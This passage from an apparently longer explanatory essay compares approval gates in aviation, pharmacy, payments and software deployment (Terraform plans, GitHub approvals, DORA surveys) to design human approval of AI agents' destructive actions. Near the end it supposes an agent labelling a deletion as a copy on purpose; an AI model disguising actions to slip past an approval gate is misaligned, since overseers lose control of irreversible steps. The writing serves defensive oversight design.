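Terraform is a tool from HashiCorp that creates and changes servers, databases and other infrastructure from configuration files. An engineer edits the files, and Terraform compares them with its record of what exists and proposes a plan. The plan marks each item that Terraform would create, change or destroy, and gives totals at the end. Some changes require Terraform to destroy an item and build a new one, and the plan shows which setting forces the replacement. A reviewer can therefore see when an edit that looks harmless would delete a database.

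Terraform can't predict every value. For example, a cloud provider may assign a server's address only after creating the server. The plan then shows "known after apply" instead of a guess, which serves the same purpose as "unknown" on a review card.

The engineer can save the plan to a file and have Terraform run exactly that file later. If Terraform's own record has changed since the plan was made, Terraform rejects the plan as stale, and someone has to make and review a new one. Many teams get less protection because they review a plan and then run the ordinary "apply" command, which makes a fresh plan. If they also use the option to skip confirmation, Terraform can carry out changes that nobody has read.

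Even with a saved plan, Terraform may not notice that somebody has changed a server by hand since the review, because it checks the plan against its own record. The file fingerprints described earlier would reveal a similar change to the invoices.

GitHub, a service for hosting and deploying code, can hold a deployment until someone approves it. A team can name up to six people or groups as required reviewers, and only one of them has to approve. Until one does, the waiting job can't read the passwords and keys that the team has stored for that deployment. A job that nobody approves fails after 30 days. A team could similarly withhold a storage agent's delete permission until someone approves the task.

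By default, the person who started a deployment can approve it if they are on the list of reviewers, and administrators can bypass the approval rule. Teams can change both settings. The approval window doesn't show what the deployment will do, so reviewers have to open the code or the logs. A team that wants reviewers to see the planned changes before approving them can have one job produce and save a Terraform plan, and a second job apply the saved file after a reviewer has read and approved it.

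DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, has the best-known results on whether approval makes deployments safer. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board deployed less often and took longer both to deliver changes and to recover from failures, while their changes failed about as often as other teams'. In DORA's 2019 survey, organisations that formally required such approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and DORA again found no evidence of fewer failures. Teams whose members clearly understood the approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be top performers.

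These are surveys, so they can't establish causation. A company may have set up an approval board because its systems kept failing, and the board could be preventing failures yet still appear useless. But DORA's explanation is plausible. A board that meets weekly and reads summaries knows less about a change than a colleague who works on the same code, and waiting for approval encourages teams to combine many changes into one large release.

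Later surveys favour quick review by colleagues. DORA reported in 2023 that teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance. But speed alone isn't enough. In the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with 3.1% faster code reviews and 1.3% faster approvals, but also with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. The 2025 survey again linked AI use with lower stability, although in that survey teams using more AI also delivered more. None of these figures measures how many faulty changes reviewers caught.

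For delegated tasks, DORA's findings suggest choosing an approver close to the work, such as somebody in the accounts department, over a central AI committee. The findings give weaker support for dropping approval. DORA recommends replacing outside approval with small changes, automated tests and fast recovery, and software teams can usually recover by restoring the previous version of a program. An agent's work can't always be undone, for example when it permanently deletes a file that has no backup.

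### How the four systems compare

| | Aviation data link | Hospital drug orders | Payments | Software deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Controller | Doctor | Payer, or an employee who enters the payment | Engineer; Terraform works out the plan |
| Who approves | Flight crew | Pharmacist | Payer, or a second employee | Colleague or named reviewer |
| What the approver sees | One standard instruction | Drug, dose and patient record, with alerts | Amount and payee | Items to create, change or destroy |
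| Receipt and approval | Logical acknowledgement, then WILCO | FHIR "received", then "accepted", but by the performer | "RCVD", then authorisation | Waiting job, then approved job |
| What silence means | Crew makes no change; controller calls by voice | Pharmacy dispenses nothing, with emergency exceptions | No payment | Nothing runs; GitHub's job fails after 30 days |
| What measurements show | Pilots often missed conflicts, most of all when automation did more than expected | Pharmacists caught 79% of filling errors; clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts | £450.7 million lost in Britain in 2024 to payments that deceived people approved | Outside approval went with slower delivery and no fewer failures |

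The measurements in the last row aren't comparable with one another, because only the pilots and pharmacists had their decisions checked against known errors. The payment and software figures are outcomes for whole systems.

### What carries over to delegated tasks

The mechanisms in these systems carry over to delegated tasks better than the results do. A code that fails when the payee changes, a plan that won't run when it is stale, and a job that can't read passwords before approval all work without anyone paying attention. Software can enforce the same limits on a storage agent, whoever wrote the request. But how well people judge the request depends on features of these systems that delegated tasks mostly lack.

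One of those features is a small number of request types. The FAA's tables list about 50 kinds of message that a crew can receive, and the rules forbid controllers to use free text for an instruction that the crew must acknowledge. Even so, the FAA notice describes crews who misread a standard message, taking "cleared to" a point "via route clearance" as permission to fly straight there when the message contained a new route. If trained pilots can misread one of about 50 standard messages, an approver will probably misread some requests that an agent writes in ordinary prose.

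A company could therefore borrow the restriction as well as the approval. It could define types such as "copy the listed files" and "delete the listed files after a verified copy", each with fixed fields, and have the gate refuse any deletion requested only in prose. The whole task shouldn't go into a form, because agents are useful for work that doesn't fit one. The finance agent can plan freely and discuss the archive with the storage agent in prose, as long as the permanent step uses a fixed type. If the gate grants only the access each type needs, a deletion labelled "copy" will fail, whether the agent chose the wrong type by accident or on purpose.

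Training is harder to copy from these fields, where pilots and pharmacists study for years and can lose their licences. The people who currently approve agents' actions often don't read the requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a test of a new consent system for agents' tools, only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is too small to show how common this is. But a company that cites the pharmacists' 79% as a reason to trust its own approvers would need to give them similar knowledge and something as definite as a drug order to check requests against.

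Only one ground facility at a time has authority over an aircraft's data link, and the aircraft's equipment automatically rejects messages from any other. Before handing an aircraft to the next facility, a controller normally has to settle any open instruction that would change its path. Agents have no such arrangement by default, and several of them can send requests about the same folder to different receiving agents. A company could let only one agent at a time request destructive changes to a folder. This would prevent two agents from issuing conflicting deletions, but it wouldn't have caught the earlier backup request, because the finance agent sent that one too.

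AI delegation may differ from these fields most in how many steps separate the person making a request from the approver. A controller's message reaches the crew as the controller wrote it, and a pharmacist can call the doctor who signed the order. In a delegated task, several agents may have reworded the request before the approver sees it. Dynamic linking would protect the final wording, including any mistakes in it, so the approver would still need the person's original message.
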